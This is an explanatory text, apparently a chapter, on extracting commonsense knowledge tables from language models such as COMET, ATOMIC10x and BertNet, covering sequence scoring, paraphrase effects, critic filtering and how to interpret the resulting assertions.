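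Copying whole triples can't explain the 49.5% on ATOMIC, because no test event occurs in the training set. But events share many words, and a few answers fit many events. Almost 93% of the objects generated by the model without pretraining also appeared as objects in the training set. Pretraining added 5 to 12 points on the six relations about PersonX, but only 2 to 4 points on the three about other people. Frequent "none" answers may have reduced the gains on those three. In a separate comparison of word overlap, the model without pretraining scored about the same as a pretrained model given a tenth of the triples, so GPT's pretraining had roughly the same effect as a tenfold increase in training data.

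A model can pick up such regularities even when training does not change its parameters. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tuned only BERT's prompt, using encyclopedic facts that did not overlap with the test. The same method drew some correct answers from a BERT with random parameters, which could not have stored any facts. It could do so partly because some answers are very common. Antarctica, for instance, is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents. With a tuned prompt, the pretrained BERT placed Snowdon, a Welsh mountain, in Antarctica, although it had answered "Wales" to a hand-written prompt.

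Zhong and colleagues then split the test facts into the 31% that simple models could predict from the training facts and the 69% that they could not. Tuning the prompt raised BERT's accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the predictable facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the others. The tuned prompts probably brought out more of BERT's knowledge, but much of the overall gain came from the training facts.

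### New subjects, new objects and new relations

In *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) examined what a knowledge model can do beyond its training triples. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on ConceptNet, ATOMIC and TupleKB, a collection of scientific commonsense such as (salt, dissolve in, water). They re-split ConceptNet and TupleKB so that the subject of a test triple never appeared in the training triples. The fine-tuned models still did far better than GPT-2 XL without fine-tuning, so they could handle new subjects.

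The models did much worse when the recorded object was absent from the training triples. This could be because unseen objects are rarer and harder to predict, so Wang and colleagues also removed training triples that contained objects from the test set. The more they removed, the worse the models did on those objects, while scores on the other test objects hardly changed. A general shortage of training data would probably have lowered both sets of scores. A knowledge model is thus more likely to predict objects that its annotators used. If a table made with one omits a cause of divorce, the reason may be that no annotator mentioned it.

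Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on two collections before fine-tuning it on the third. The earlier fine-tuning did not help, even when they used only 1% of the third collection. If fine-tuning taught a general skill of stating commonsense, some of it should have carried over. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, training on currencies did help with capitals, but the two formats were nearly identical. What a knowledge model learns seems closely tied to the relations and phrasing of the collection it is trained on.

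Even success on a new subject doesn't prove that the model already knew the answer. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe. They fine-tuned language models to match places with animals, without telling the models the rule, and then tested them on places left out of the training examples. A model that has learned to match Paris with the crab can do the same for Munich. It can't have learned Munich's animal in pretraining, so it must combine its knowledge of geography with a link it learned from the new examples. Across 70 relations and eleven models, this generalization worked best where a simple classifier could easily read the original answer, here the continent, from the model's internal states.

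The same could happen with opinions about people. Suppose the training triples describe surgeons and barristers as arrogant, and the knowledge model then describes bankers as arrogant. The model learned in pretraining that these professions are similar, but its description of bankers as arrogant may come entirely from the annotators. This weakens the argument from unseen subjects that Hwang and colleagues made for the interface view.

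A triple that appears only after fine-tuning might still reflect an association in the original model that was too weak to show up in its output. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), which studied how fast a model learns the identifiers of medical terms, suggests that fine-tuning often strengthens a weak association from pretraining instead of creating a new one.

### Checks on individual triples

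An inspector can use the same methods to trace particular rows of a table. One check is to train a randomly initialized copy of the model on the same triples and run it on the same query subjects. If both models produce a triple, the training data is enough to explain it. The original model may still have learned it in pretraining, as GPT surely learned that eggs are food, so the triple is uninformative about pretraining. A triple that only the pretrained model produces is better evidence, but the control misses cases like Munich's crab, because a copy without pretraining hasn't learned that Paris and Munich are on the same continent.

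Few-shot fine-tuning limits how much the model can learn from the triples. It is best to repeat the fine-tuning with several samples of triples and keep the assertions that recur, since results with three triples per relation varied considerably between samples. The inspector can also select triples that the original model already completes correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) similarly counts performance on facts the model already knew as adaptation to the format, and performance on unknown facts as new learning. The weak result for GPT-2 XL suggests that a poor model may need more examples, but current models are far more capable.

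Removing the overlap and training again is worthwhile for sensitive topics. To test whether (nurse, IsA, female) comes from pretraining, an inspector would delete every training triple that mentions nurses, along with those about midwives, secretaries and other jobs that could supply the same pattern. If the retrained model still produces the triple, pretraining is the more likely source. Software can help find related triples, but not reliably. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured novelty by the distance between word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways, and this measure's correlation with human judgments was only 0.22 to 0.47, so people need to read the closest training triples for any row that matters.

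The remaining check is to fine-tune the same language model on a second collection of triples and ask both versions the same questions. An assertion that both produce, and that neither collection contains or suggests, probably comes from pretraining. The collections need to be independent but share relations. ConceptNet and ATOMIC 2020 are a poor pair because about 46% of ConceptNet's commonsense triples are also in ATOMIC 2020. ConceptNet and the original ATOMIC have almost no triples in common, but few of their relations are comparable. ConceptNet and Ascent++ are more suitable because they share relations but come from different sources.

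Both collections also need to be accurate. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on TransOMCS, an automatically extracted collection in which judges accepted 41.7% of the triples. Fine-tuning lowered the share of the model's answers that judges accepted, on questions from that collection, from 28.7% to 26.9%. If a model trained on such data fails to produce an assertion, the bad examples are as likely to be the cause as a gap in what the model learned in pretraining.

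## Running a knowledge model over thousands of subjects

Two years after COMET appeared, more than 300 papers had cited it, but nobody had published a table of its answers. Nguyen and Razniewski then generated knowledge models' answers in bulk and stored them, a process called materialization. They fine-tuned two language models, GPT2-XL and BART, on each of two collections, ConceptNet and Ascent++, producing four knowledge models and four tables. Both language models are obsolete, but anyone running a current model over a list of subjects has to make similar choices and can misread the results in the same ways.

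### From 10,926 subjects to 1.4 million assertions

For training, Nguyen and Razniewski kept the English triples of 13 relations, including AtLocation, CapableOf, HasA and UsedFor. ConceptNet supplied 207,210 of these triples and Ascent++ about 2 million. IsA is not among the 13, so none of the four tables can contain (nurse, IsA, female), though the same stereotype could appear under another relation, for instance as (nurse, HasProperty, female).

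Their query subjects were the 10,926 subjects with at least two assertions in ConceptNet under these relations. This rule probably excludes many obscure phrases, but it also means that these subjects were already in the training data of the models fine-tuned on ConceptNet, so some rows in their tables will repeat training triples.

They combined every subject with every relation, whether or not the combination made sense, and kept ten answers to each of the resulting 142,038 questions:

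10,926 subjects × 13 relations × 10 answers = 1,420,380 assertions

Both models generated answers using beam search with ten beams and no random sampling, so a second run should produce the same table. The search stopped once it had ten complete phrases, even if an unfinished phrase might have scored better. The length limit was 16 tokens for GPT2-XL and 24 for BART, and a further setting stopped BART from repeating any three-token sequence.

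Nguyen and Razniewski then removed duplicates. BART's two tables stayed at 1,420,380 assertions each, but the table from GPT2-XL trained on ConceptNet shrank by 31% to 976,296, or about seven distinct answers per question. GPT2-XL's other table shrank to 1,271,295. The duplicates probably arose because beam search returns ten different token sequences, and different sequences can spell the same text. This step removes only exact repeats, so "visit patient" and "visit patients" remain as two assertions about doctors.

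### What a sequence score measures

Each stored assertion has a sequence score, which comes from the probabilities the model gave to the object's tokens. Nguyen and Razniewski describe it as the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. However, they took the scores from a software library whose documentation, Hugging Face's *Generation*, shows that the library divides this sum by a power of the output's length. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the default power is 1. With n tokens in the object, the score is then an average:

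score(o) = [ log p(o₁ | s, r) + … + log p(oₙ | s, r, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁) ] / n

The published ranks confirm that the scores can't be plain sums. In the table from GPT2-XL trained on ConceptNet, (elephant, CapableOf, climb tree) has a score of −0.839 and ranks 638,048th. If −0.839 were a sum, the model would have given "climb tree" a probability of about 0.43. The probabilities of all answers to a question add up to at most 1, so at most two of them can exceed 0.43. Across 142,038 questions, at most 284,076 assertions could then rank above this one, but more than twice as many do.

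Summing the log probabilities of an answer's tokens can rank answers differently from averaging them. In an invented example, a model completes "You are likely to find a glove in a" with "drawer" at a probability of 0.30 and with "sock" at 0.12. After "sock", it gives "drawer" a probability of 0.95, so "sock drawer" has a probability of 0.114. The sum favours short phrases and ranks "drawer" first (−1.20 against −2.17). The average favours phrases with predictable endings and ranks "sock drawer" first (−1.09 against −1.20), although it is less than half as probable as "drawer".

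Neither version measures how confident the model is that a statement is true, because part of any score reflects how common the words are. *STRIVE* (2026) points out that when researchers rank sentences by total log-probability, a sentence with a frequent word such as "doctor" can rank highest whether or not the word fits the event.

### How paraphrases divide the probability

A sequence score rates one wording of an answer. Because the probabilities of all wordings add up to 1, a fact that people phrase in many ways splits its probability among them, so each wording can score lower than a fact with one standard phrasing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in GPT-3. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, the model gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

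The same effect can put a false assertion at the top of a table. The numbers below are invented, for four answers to the question of where to find a polar bear. Each answer has two tokens, so dividing by length does not change the order.

| Object | True? | Probability | Sequence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Pole | no | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| the Arctic | yes | 0.22 | −0.76 |
| Arctic region | yes | 0.16 | −0.92 |
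| far north | yes | 0.10 | −1.15 |

The three true answers mean nearly the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.48, but each ranks below the South Pole, which has 0.30. Someone who kept only the most probable answer to each question would record that the model places polar bears at the South Pole, although it is more likely to place them in the Arctic.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found cases of this in recent models. When the correct answer was St Basil's Cathedral, one model gave a combined probability of 0.501 to tokens that begin an accepted name for the cathedral, including 0.244 to "Saint" and 0.115 to "St". But the most probable single token was "Mos", at 0.312, which led to a wrong answer. They found this pattern mainly in small models and in models without instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to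 follow requests. In large instruction-tuned models, one wording usually gets nearly all the probability of its meaning, and errors occur when a wrong answer has an even more probable wording. GPT2-XL and BART are small and have no instruction tuning, so the problem probably affects their tables more than it would affect a current chatbot's.

According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), paraphrases cannot change the winner if the gap between the top two answers is larger than the total probability of all the other wordings. If the best answer has 0.6 and the second 0.1, everything else has at most 0.3, so no other answer can overtake the best one even with its paraphrases counted. In the polar bear example, the gap is 0.08 and the other wordings have 0.48, so paraphrases could change the ranking. This check needs the probability of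 each whole phrase, which a user can recover by multiplying the average log probability by the number of tokens and exponentiating the result.

Where the ranking is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of each answer's paraphrases. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) instead score each answer by its most probable paraphrase, because they want to know whether a model knows a fact in any form. They also show that averaging over tokens doesn't solve the problem. They trained an English and a Spanish model on translations of the same texts, so the two should know the same things. On a set of school science questions, the English model beat the Spanish one by 5.3 points with answers ranked by total log-probability, and by 8.0 points with answers ranked by the average per token. The two models did equally well when they wrote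 their own answers.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for the higher probability of common wordings by dividing an answer's probability by its probability in a neutral context. For a triple, this could mean dividing the probability of "useful" after "a hammer is" by its probability after the relation alone. The correction raised GPT-3's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test built from ConceptNet, from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. Because the effect varies by task, the correction is worth testing on a sample of triples before applying it to a whole table.

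### Measuring typicality, saliency and recall

Nguyen and Razniewski used human judges to estimate how accurate and relevant the assertions were. For typicality, they limited each table to the 100 top-ranked assertions per subject, then drew 500 assertions from it at random. Three crowdworkers rated each assertion on a four-point scale, or declined if they didn't know the subject. An assertion passed if the majority chose one of the top two points.

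Nguyen and colleagues had used the same kind of scale for Ascent++, and the scale's second point was "sometimes or likely true". An assertion that some bikes have three wheels could therefore count as typical, so a typicality of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the assertions hold for most instances of their subjects.

For saliency, the judges imagined having two minutes to tell a child about the subject and rated whether they would mention the statement. A true statement can fail this test because it is too obvious or too dull. The 500 assertions came from the ten top-ranked per subject, so a table's saliency and typicality describe different sets of rows. Both measures also depend on the sequence scores, which determine which generated assertions rank in the top ten or the top hundred.

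Recall measures how much of a human-written reference set a table contains. The reference set is the same 22,600 sentences used to evaluate Ascent++. These come from Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*. The researchers showed 30 British volunteers the name of a thing, such as a zebra, and asked each to list at least five of its features. They merged synonyms, such as "lives in the sea" and "lives in the ocean", and kept features that at least two people had listed. All the concepts are concrete things, so a table's recall shows little about how well it covers wars or divorces.

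A program compares a table with these sentences by converting every sentence and assertion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finding the most similar assertion for each sentence. The sentence counts as found if the similarity reaches a threshold. Only exact matches count at a threshold of 1.00, but close paraphrases also count at slightly lower thresholds.

A table's other assertions may be true even if its recall is low, because people list only a fraction of what they know. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected features in a similar way for *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* and got about 20 per concept. They then had two language models check every concept against about 8,200 collected features, and the models accepted about 700 per concept. Some of those will be mistakes, but many are true statements that people wouldn't think to list.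 For example, most people mention a long neck for giraffes and swans but not for beer bottles, though they agree when asked that a beer bottle has one.

### More assertions, but how many more facts?

The table below gives the results for the two training collections and the four generated tables. Recall is at a threshold of 0.98, and sizes include at most 100 assertions per subject.

| Knowledge base | Typicality | Saliency | Recall | Assertions |
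|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 93.6% | 80.0% | 1.7% | 164,291 |
| GPT2-XL trained on ConceptNet | 66.6% | 63.8% | 7.3% | 967,343 |
| BART trained on ConceptNet | 72.6% | 63.4% | 3.7% | 1,092,600 |
| Ascent++ | 78.4% | 62.8% | 7.9% | 202,026 |
| GPT2-XL trained on Ascent++ | 57.2% | 37.2% | 4.9% | 1,091,662 |
| BART trained on Ascent++ | 69.8% | 50.6% | 1.9% | 1,092,600 |

Every generated table has a lower typicality than the collection its model was trained on. With samples of 500, chance can shift a percentage by about four points in either direction, but the drops from ConceptNet and the larger one from Ascent++ are well outside that range. The ten top-ranked assertions from the models trained on ConceptNet are about as salient as those in Ascent++, so models seem to learn from volunteers' triples what people find worth mentioning.

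BART's higher typicality may be partly due to the limit of 100 assertions per subject. BART produced 130 distinct assertions for each subject, so the limit removed the 30 that ranked lowest. GPT2-XL trained on ConceptNet averaged only 89, so 99% of its assertions remained, including the weakest.

The size of the generated tables partly makes up for their lower accuracy. Judges rated 66.6% of the sampled assertions from GPT2-XL trained on ConceptNet as typical, which implies about 644,000 typical assertions out of 967,343. That is more than four times as many as in ConceptNet, where 93.6% of 164,291 is about 154,000. GPT2-XL also produces far more untypical assertions, about 207,000 (21.4%) compared with about 6,000 (3.6%) in ConceptNet. The remaining assertions in each sample presumably had no clear majority or a subject the judges didn't know.

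But the 644,000 figure counts wordings, so the same fact can be counted several times. If the average fact appeared in just over four wordings, the generated table would contain no more typical facts than ConceptNet has typical assertions. Nobody has measured the actual average. When Nguyen and colleagues grouped the paraphrases in the raw material for Ascent++, 15 million distinct triples became 7.5 million groups, or two wordings per fact. At that rate, the generated table would still have about 322,000 typical facts, twice as many as ConceptNet. The table may well be more repetitive than that, because beam search looks for the most probable phrases, which tend to resemble one another. ConceptNet also contains rewordings, which makes the comparison slightly fairer.

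Redundancy also distorts the 66.6%, because the judges saw a random sample of wordings. A table with eight wordings of "doctors treat patients" and one of "doctors sell shoes" would have a typicality of 89%, though only one of its two distinct claims is true. Repeated mistakes lower the figure instead, so the typicality of distinct claims could be higher or lower than the published one.

### Why recall rose for ConceptNet but not for Ascent++

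Recall is less vulnerable to redundancy because each reference sentence counts only once, although a fact worded several ways has more chances to match. By this measure, the models added a good deal to ConceptNet. At the 0.98 threshold, GPT2-XL raised recall from 1.7% to 7.3%, or from about 380 reference sentences to about 1,650. ConceptNet had only one location for rabbits, the meadow, and both models added others, such as the wilderness, a zoo, a cage and a pet store. BART's overall gain was smaller and depended on allowing slight rewording. When only exact matches counted, its recall was 1.0%, compared with 0.9% for ConceptNet.

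For Ascent++, recall fell from 7.9% to 4.9% with GPT2-XL and to 1.9% with BART, although both generated tables are more than five times as large as the original. Nguyen and Razniewski suspect that the models had little to add because, like Ascent++, they drew on web pages. ConceptNet was sparse and came largely from volunteers, so a model trained on a large part of the web could fill many of its gaps.

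This explains why recall did not rise, but not why it fell, since a model that learned everything in Ascent++ and nothing more should have matched its recall. Recall probably fell because the table holds only ten probable answers per question, which may leave out correct but unusual training triples. Keeping the training triples alongside the generated ones would give the widest coverage, and labeling each row with its source would make it easier to see what the language model contributed.

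Ascent++ is also less accurate than ConceptNet, so the models trained on it learned from worse examples. The experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of overlapping text, because the two collections differ in both. Testing a third collection that is accurate but drawn from the web would help decide between the two explanations.

### Recurring errors

Nguyen and Razniewski did not use a critic to filter the answers, so the tables show what the models produced, including four common kinds of error. In the first, the model links two things that often occur together with a relation that does not hold between them, as in (locomotive, AtLocation, bus stop), (supermarket, CapableOf, buy milk) and (running, CapableOf, put on shoes). People do buy milk in supermarkets and put on shoes before running, but the subject has the wrong role.

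A knowledge model answers even questions that make no sense. One such answer was (war, Desires, kill people). At most, this row shows that the model associates war with killing, not that it believes wars have desires. A table contains many such answers, and nothing in the triple itself distinguishes them from answers to sensible questions. Looking first at combinations of subject and relation that make sense, such as what a soldier desires, helps avoid some of these misreadings.

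Models also copy the subject into the object. A BART model trained on ConceptNet generated 130 objects for "chicken", and 45 of them contained the word "chicken", as in (chicken, CapableOf, cook chicken) and (chicken, UsedFor, feed chicken). Nguyen and colleagues saw the same problem in a model trained on ATOMIC 2020, which listed beer among the things that beer is made of. A text search can easily find these rows, but deleting them all would also remove reasonable assertions, such as that chickens are found in a chicken coop.

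Quantities are another weakness. Asked what a bike has, GPT2-XL trained on ConceptNet ranked "four wheels" first, "two wheels" third, "three wheels" fourth and "twelve wheels" fifth. Ten answers about a rabbit's location can all be right, since a rabbit can be in a meadow, a zoo or a cage, but an ordinary bike has only one number of wheels. The full list suggests that the model has learned that bikes have wheels but not how many. A reader who saw only the first answer would conclude that the model believes bikes have four. To find out whether the model has a consistent belief about the number, an inspector would have to ask about it directly, in several wordings.

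The last common error is the near-duplicate. BART's first two answers for what a doctor is capable of were "visit patient" and "visit patients", and GPT2-XL trained on Ascent++ generated both "prescribe medication" and "prescribe drug". Each duplicate takes one of the ten places that could have gone to a different fact. Nguyen and Razniewski suggest grouping similar assertions, as in Ascent++. Adding up the probabilities within each group would also correct rankings distorted by paraphrases. However, the embeddings used to compare meanings represent quantities poorly. A program that merges "prescribe medication" with "prescribe drug" may also merge "two wheels" with "four wheels", hiding a contradiction that an inspector would want to see.

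## Prompting a general model and filtering its answers

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) extracted 6.46 million triples from GPT-3 by prompting alone. They gave it a few solved examples at a time and had it write both the subjects and the objects. They named the collection ATOMIC10x because it has about ten times as many triples as ATOMIC 2020 for the same relations. They then trained a critic on human judgments and used it to delete the weaker triples, which made the collection more accurate but less informative about GPT-3.

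### From ten examples to millions of triples

ATOMIC 2020 has only about 6,200 events for these relations, so West and colleagues first used GPT-3 to generate more. They picked 100 well-formed events from ATOMIC 2020, such as "PersonX looks at flowers". Each prompt contained a numbered list of ten of these, drawn at random, and GPT-3 completed line eleven. They sampled each token from the smallest set of tokens that together had 90% of the probability, and penalized words that GPT-3 had already used. This produced 165,000 different events.

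GPT-3 then wrote ten objects for every event under each of seven relations: xAttr, xReact, xEffect, xIntent, xWant, xNeed and HinderedBy.

165,000 events × 7 relations × 10 answers = 11,550,000 answers

After West and colleagues removed duplicates and fragments of one or two characters, 6,456,300 triples remained, or 56% of the answers. Random sampling can return the same object several times. If eight out of ten answers are that someone who stays up all night wants to sleep, GPT-3 produces that assertion more reliably than one that appears once. Removing the duplicates discards this information.

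The largest version of GPT-3 generated the events, but it was too expensive to use for the nearly 12 million objects, so Curie, a smaller version, generated those. The collection cost about $6,000, or a tenth of a cent per triple, compared with about six cents per triple for ATOMIC 2020.

### How the wording carries the relation

West and colleagues expressed each relation in ordinary English. The prompt for xAttr, for example, has three parts.

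| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Task description | "Next, how are people seen in each situation?" |
| First of ten solved examples | "Devin bullies Jean. Devin is seen as dominant." |
| Case to complete | "Alex makes Chris wait. Alex is seen as" |

For the other relations, the event can stay the same while the words around it change. "Alex feels" is used for xReact, "Alex intends" for xIntent, and "This is hindered if" for HinderedBy. West and colleagues found that numbering the examples and using names instead of "PersonX" helped. They put the placeholders back afterwards.

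Each of these choices affects what an inspector can learn. Most of the names, such as Devin, Jamie and Riley, suit either sex, so the table can't show whether GPT-3 would describe Maria and Michael differently. To find out, an inspector would have to repeat the prompts with other names and keep the names in the stored rows.

West and colleagues also give two versions of the xNeed prompt. One is about what needs to be true for an event to take place, such as a jogger needing to wear running shoes. The other begins with "Before" and is about what the person has to do, such as apply before getting a job offer. The answers grouped under xNeed therefore come from both a prompt about conditions and a prompt about actions.

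The solved examples can also suggest answers. One HinderedBy example says that a lack of health insurance could stop someone from taking a friend to the emergency room, an obstacle that would puzzle readers in many countries. If the table often lists a lack of insurance as an obstacle to medical care, an inspector should run the prompt again without that example before treating the pattern as GPT-3's own assumption.

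The form of the sentence also limits the range of answers. GPT-3 mostly completed "Alex feels" with one or two words, and its million xReact triples contain only about 2,000 different objects. In ATOMIC 2020, people used 12,000 different objects in 62,000 xReact triples. The HinderedBy prompt calls for a whole clause, and GPT-3 gave 874,000 different objects for it. So the small number of different feelings may be due to the prompt as much as to the model.

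### Training a critic

Three crowdworkers rated each of 3,000 triples from ATOMIC10x, and a triple passed if most of them called it at least sometimes or likely true. They accepted 78.5%, compared with 86.8% of a sample from ATOMIC 2020. To raise the acceptance rate, West and colleagues collected one rating for each of another 10,000 random triples. They used 8,000 of these to train the critic and the rest to tune and test it. The critic is built from a version of RoBERTa (a gap-filling model similar to BERT) that had already been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scores every triple, and the user deletes those that score below a chosen cutoff.

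West and colleagues describe the result as a new generator, whose probabilities are those of GPT-3 multiplied by the critic's verdict:

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x | p) × A(x)

Here x is a triple, p is the prompt, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the triple and 0 if not. ∝ means that the remaining probabilities are scaled up until they add to 1. Nobody has to calculate this, because generating triples and deleting the rejected ones has the same effect.

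The critic deletes triples like one that pairs "X cannot find his shirt" with the effect that X is wearing a shirt. Suppose GPT-3 gave that effect a probability of 0.4, "looks in the laundry" 0.3, "is late for work" 0.2 and "buys a new shirt" 0.1. After the critic removes the first answer, the probabilities of the others rise to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Looking in the laundry is now the most probable answer, and the filtered output doesn't show that GPT-3 had given a contradiction the highest probability.

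Other triples fail because the event itself is odd, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath". To see how much this matters, West and colleagues trained critics on parts of the triple and measured their average precision, which is high when a critic ranks acceptable triples above unacceptable ones. A random ranking scored 79.3, a critic given only the object 81.9, one given only the event 86.2, and the full critic 94.0. So the critic relies quite heavily on the event alone. If it scores an event poorly, it may delete most of the 70 answers about it, and a reader of the filtered table could wrongly conclude that GPT-3 had generated none.

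Ranking triples by the total or average log-probability GPT-3 gave them separated good from bad much less well than the critic did. This is further evidence that a sequence's probability does not measure its truth.

### What each cutoff removes

The next table shows the trade-off between size and accuracy. The last two columns give the size of each version multiplied by the share that the judges accepted and by the share they did not.

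| Triples kept | Accepted | Acceptable triples | Other triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (all) | 78.5% | 5.1 million | 1.4 million |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million | 0.4 million |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million | 0.1 million |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million | 0.1 million |

The strictest cutoff deletes about 4 million triples, roughly 2.7 million of them acceptable. The mildest cutoff is far more efficient, deleting 0.8 million bad triples and 0.6 million acceptable ones. The strictest cutoff deletes only 0.5 million more bad triples than the mildest, but 2.1 million more acceptable ones. These figures are estimates from samples and could be off by about 100,000, which wouldn't change the overall pattern.

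West and colleagues checked whether a strict critic keeps only safe, repetitive statements, and found that the filtered triples were less repetitive than the full collection. They removed triples until no two answers to the same question shared much of their wording, which left 68% of the full collection and 80% of the most strictly filtered version. They suggest that GPT-3 falls back on stock phrases when it is wrong, which would make its mistakes easier for the critic to recognize. The measure compares only wording, so it can't show whether the filtered triples cover a wider range of ideas.

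Filtering also makes different models look alike. West and colleagues repeated the procedure with two weaker models, GPT-J and T5-11B, and with the human-written triples of ATOMIC 2020. Each source had its own critic, trained on 1,400 ratings.

| Source | Accepted, unfiltered | Best half | Best 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 84.0% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3 (Curie) | 79.3% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
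| GPT-J | 71.7% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| T5-11B | 64.7% | 84.7% | 92.2% |

Before filtering, GPT-3 led T5 by almost 15 points. After filtering to the best 30%, T5 was slightly ahead, but each of those figures rests on only 90 triples, too few for the order to be meaningful. A cheap model with a critic is therefore enough to build a large table of true statements, but comparing models by their filtered tables hides most of the difference between them.

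### When to filter and when to label

A filtered table reflects both the generator and the critic. If a row is missing, either GPT-3 never wrote it or the critic rejected it. The critic mostly removes rows that an auditor wants to see, such as contradictions and false claims that the model repeats.

The critic doesn't safeguard against prejudice either. The rating form had a separate box for prejudiced or offensive material, but West and colleagues trained the critic only on whether raters had accepted a triple. If a rater accepts a stereotype as sometimes true, the critic learns to keep it. They read 100 generated examples and found nothing seriously harmful except one with adult content. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 65,000 such triples.

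Filtering makes sense when another program will use the statements as facts. In *generated knowledge prompting*, for example, one model writes relevant statements and a second model reads them before answering a question. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) notes that false statements can mislead the second model and reports better answers after filtering GPT-3's statements by plausibility.

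For inspection, it is better to keep every triple and store the critic's score in an extra column. Readers can then apply any cutoff, or start with the lowest-scoring triples. Some of these will be one-off slips and others will be errors the model makes consistently, and repeated sampling can help separate the two. Keeping every triple also lets readers correct the labels later if the critic turns out to be wrong about a whole topic.

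The raw output is worth keeping as well, along with the prompts, the names, the model version and the number of times each answer appeared. An inspector may not be able to regenerate the output, because companies withdraw old models. Even removing fragments and badly formed answers is safer on a copy.

A model can also filter its own answers. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), a model challenges the triples it has inferred from a text, gives a reason for each one it discards, and writes a correction, which it then challenges in the same way. This improves the final table, but the discarded triples, which the table omits, are also useful evidence. A model that states a triple and then rejects it does not affirm it consistently, so the triple does not meet the working definition of a belief.

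Some kinds of output, such as an association between "nurse" and "woman", are neither true nor false, so testing them for truth makes no sense. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave three language models about 12,000 cue words and collected the words each model associated with them. They compared these associations with people's responses to the same cues and showed how to look for gender stereotypes in both.

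### The student is not a copy of its teacher

West and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on ATOMIC10x, which GPT-3 had generated. They tested both models on 1,000 questions about events from ATOMIC 2020 that GPT-2 XL had not seen in training. Judges accepted 78.4% of GPT-2 XL's answers and 73.3% of GPT-3's. GPT-2 XL's acceptance rate rose to 87.5% when it was trained on the most strictly filtered version of ATOMIC10x, compared with 81.5% when it was trained on the human-written triples.

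Student models rarely outperform their teachers. West and colleagues suggest that generating the triples and training on them filtered out some of GPT-3's mistakes and helped the student specialize in one kind of knowledge. An error that GPT-3 makes only occasionally would have little influence on the student, which mainly learns the common patterns. Whatever the cause, the student evidently answers differently from GPT-3, and more so after training on filtered data. Running it on new subjects takes little compute, but its answers are weak evidence of what GPT-3 would have said.

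### Other ways to select assertions

Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *I2D2*, used a critic to select training data for the model that generated the statements. They wanted generic statements, such as "birds can fly", from GPT-2 XL, which is far weaker than GPT-3. They prepared 1.6 million sentence openings, such as "A bicycle has", and kept the completions short by restricting the words that GPT-2 XL could use. A critic trained on 12,000 rated examples selected the good statements from about 16 million. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the selected statements and repeated the cycle. The share of valid statements before filtering rose from 45% to 58% and then 62%. After filtering, it was over 90%.

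Only the first round's statements come from the original GPT-2 XL. From the second round on, filtering by the critic has already shaped the model's parameters, so storing the rejected statements no longer undoes its effect. The filtering also reflects the judgments of the human raters, who Bhagavatula and colleagues note were North American. They add that the collection mostly represents what is true in that region.

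To estimate how many different statements they had per concept, leaving paraphrases aside, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. It involves drawing a sample of M statements, drawing a second sample of C, and counting the R statements in the second sample that match one in the first. The estimated total is

N = (M + 1)(C + 1) / (R + 1) − 1

With two samples of 200 statements each and 40 matches between them, N is about 984. By this method, their collection had at least three times as many different statements per concept as GenericsKB, which was extracted from text. They matched statements by shared words, which misses some paraphrases, but the check takes little effort and would suit the tables from COMET-style models.

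Hao, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *BertNet*, used no human ratings to select assertions. A user defines a relation with one sentence, such as "The potential risk of A is B", and a few example pairs, such as eating candy and tooth decay. A paraphrasing program turns the sentence into at least ten prompts. The language model then searches for subjects and objects that fit them, scoring each pair on each prompt:

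f(h, t, p) = ⅔ log P(h, t | p) + ⅓ min{ log P(h | p), log P(t | p, h) }

Here h is the subject, t the object and p the prompt. The second term penalizes pairs in which either half is improbable. A pair's final score is its average score over all the prompts, weighted toward prompts that fit the example pairs well.

Hao and colleagues used RoBERTa to extract 122,000 triples for 487 relations, and judges accepted 65.3% of them. On a set of twelve relations, the weighted prompts reached 73%, compared with 60% for a single hand-written prompt. As usual, the acceptance rate fell as more triples were included, from 81.8% of the top 2,200 for these relations to 58.6% of the top 23,600.

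This method suits inspection better than a critic because it selects what the model produces across wordings, whether or not people agree with it. Hao and colleagues overstate the results when they suggest that one can regard them as the model's "beliefs". A pair can have a high average despite a poor score on one wording, common words raise the score, and nobody checked whether RoBERTa uses these assertions in other answers.

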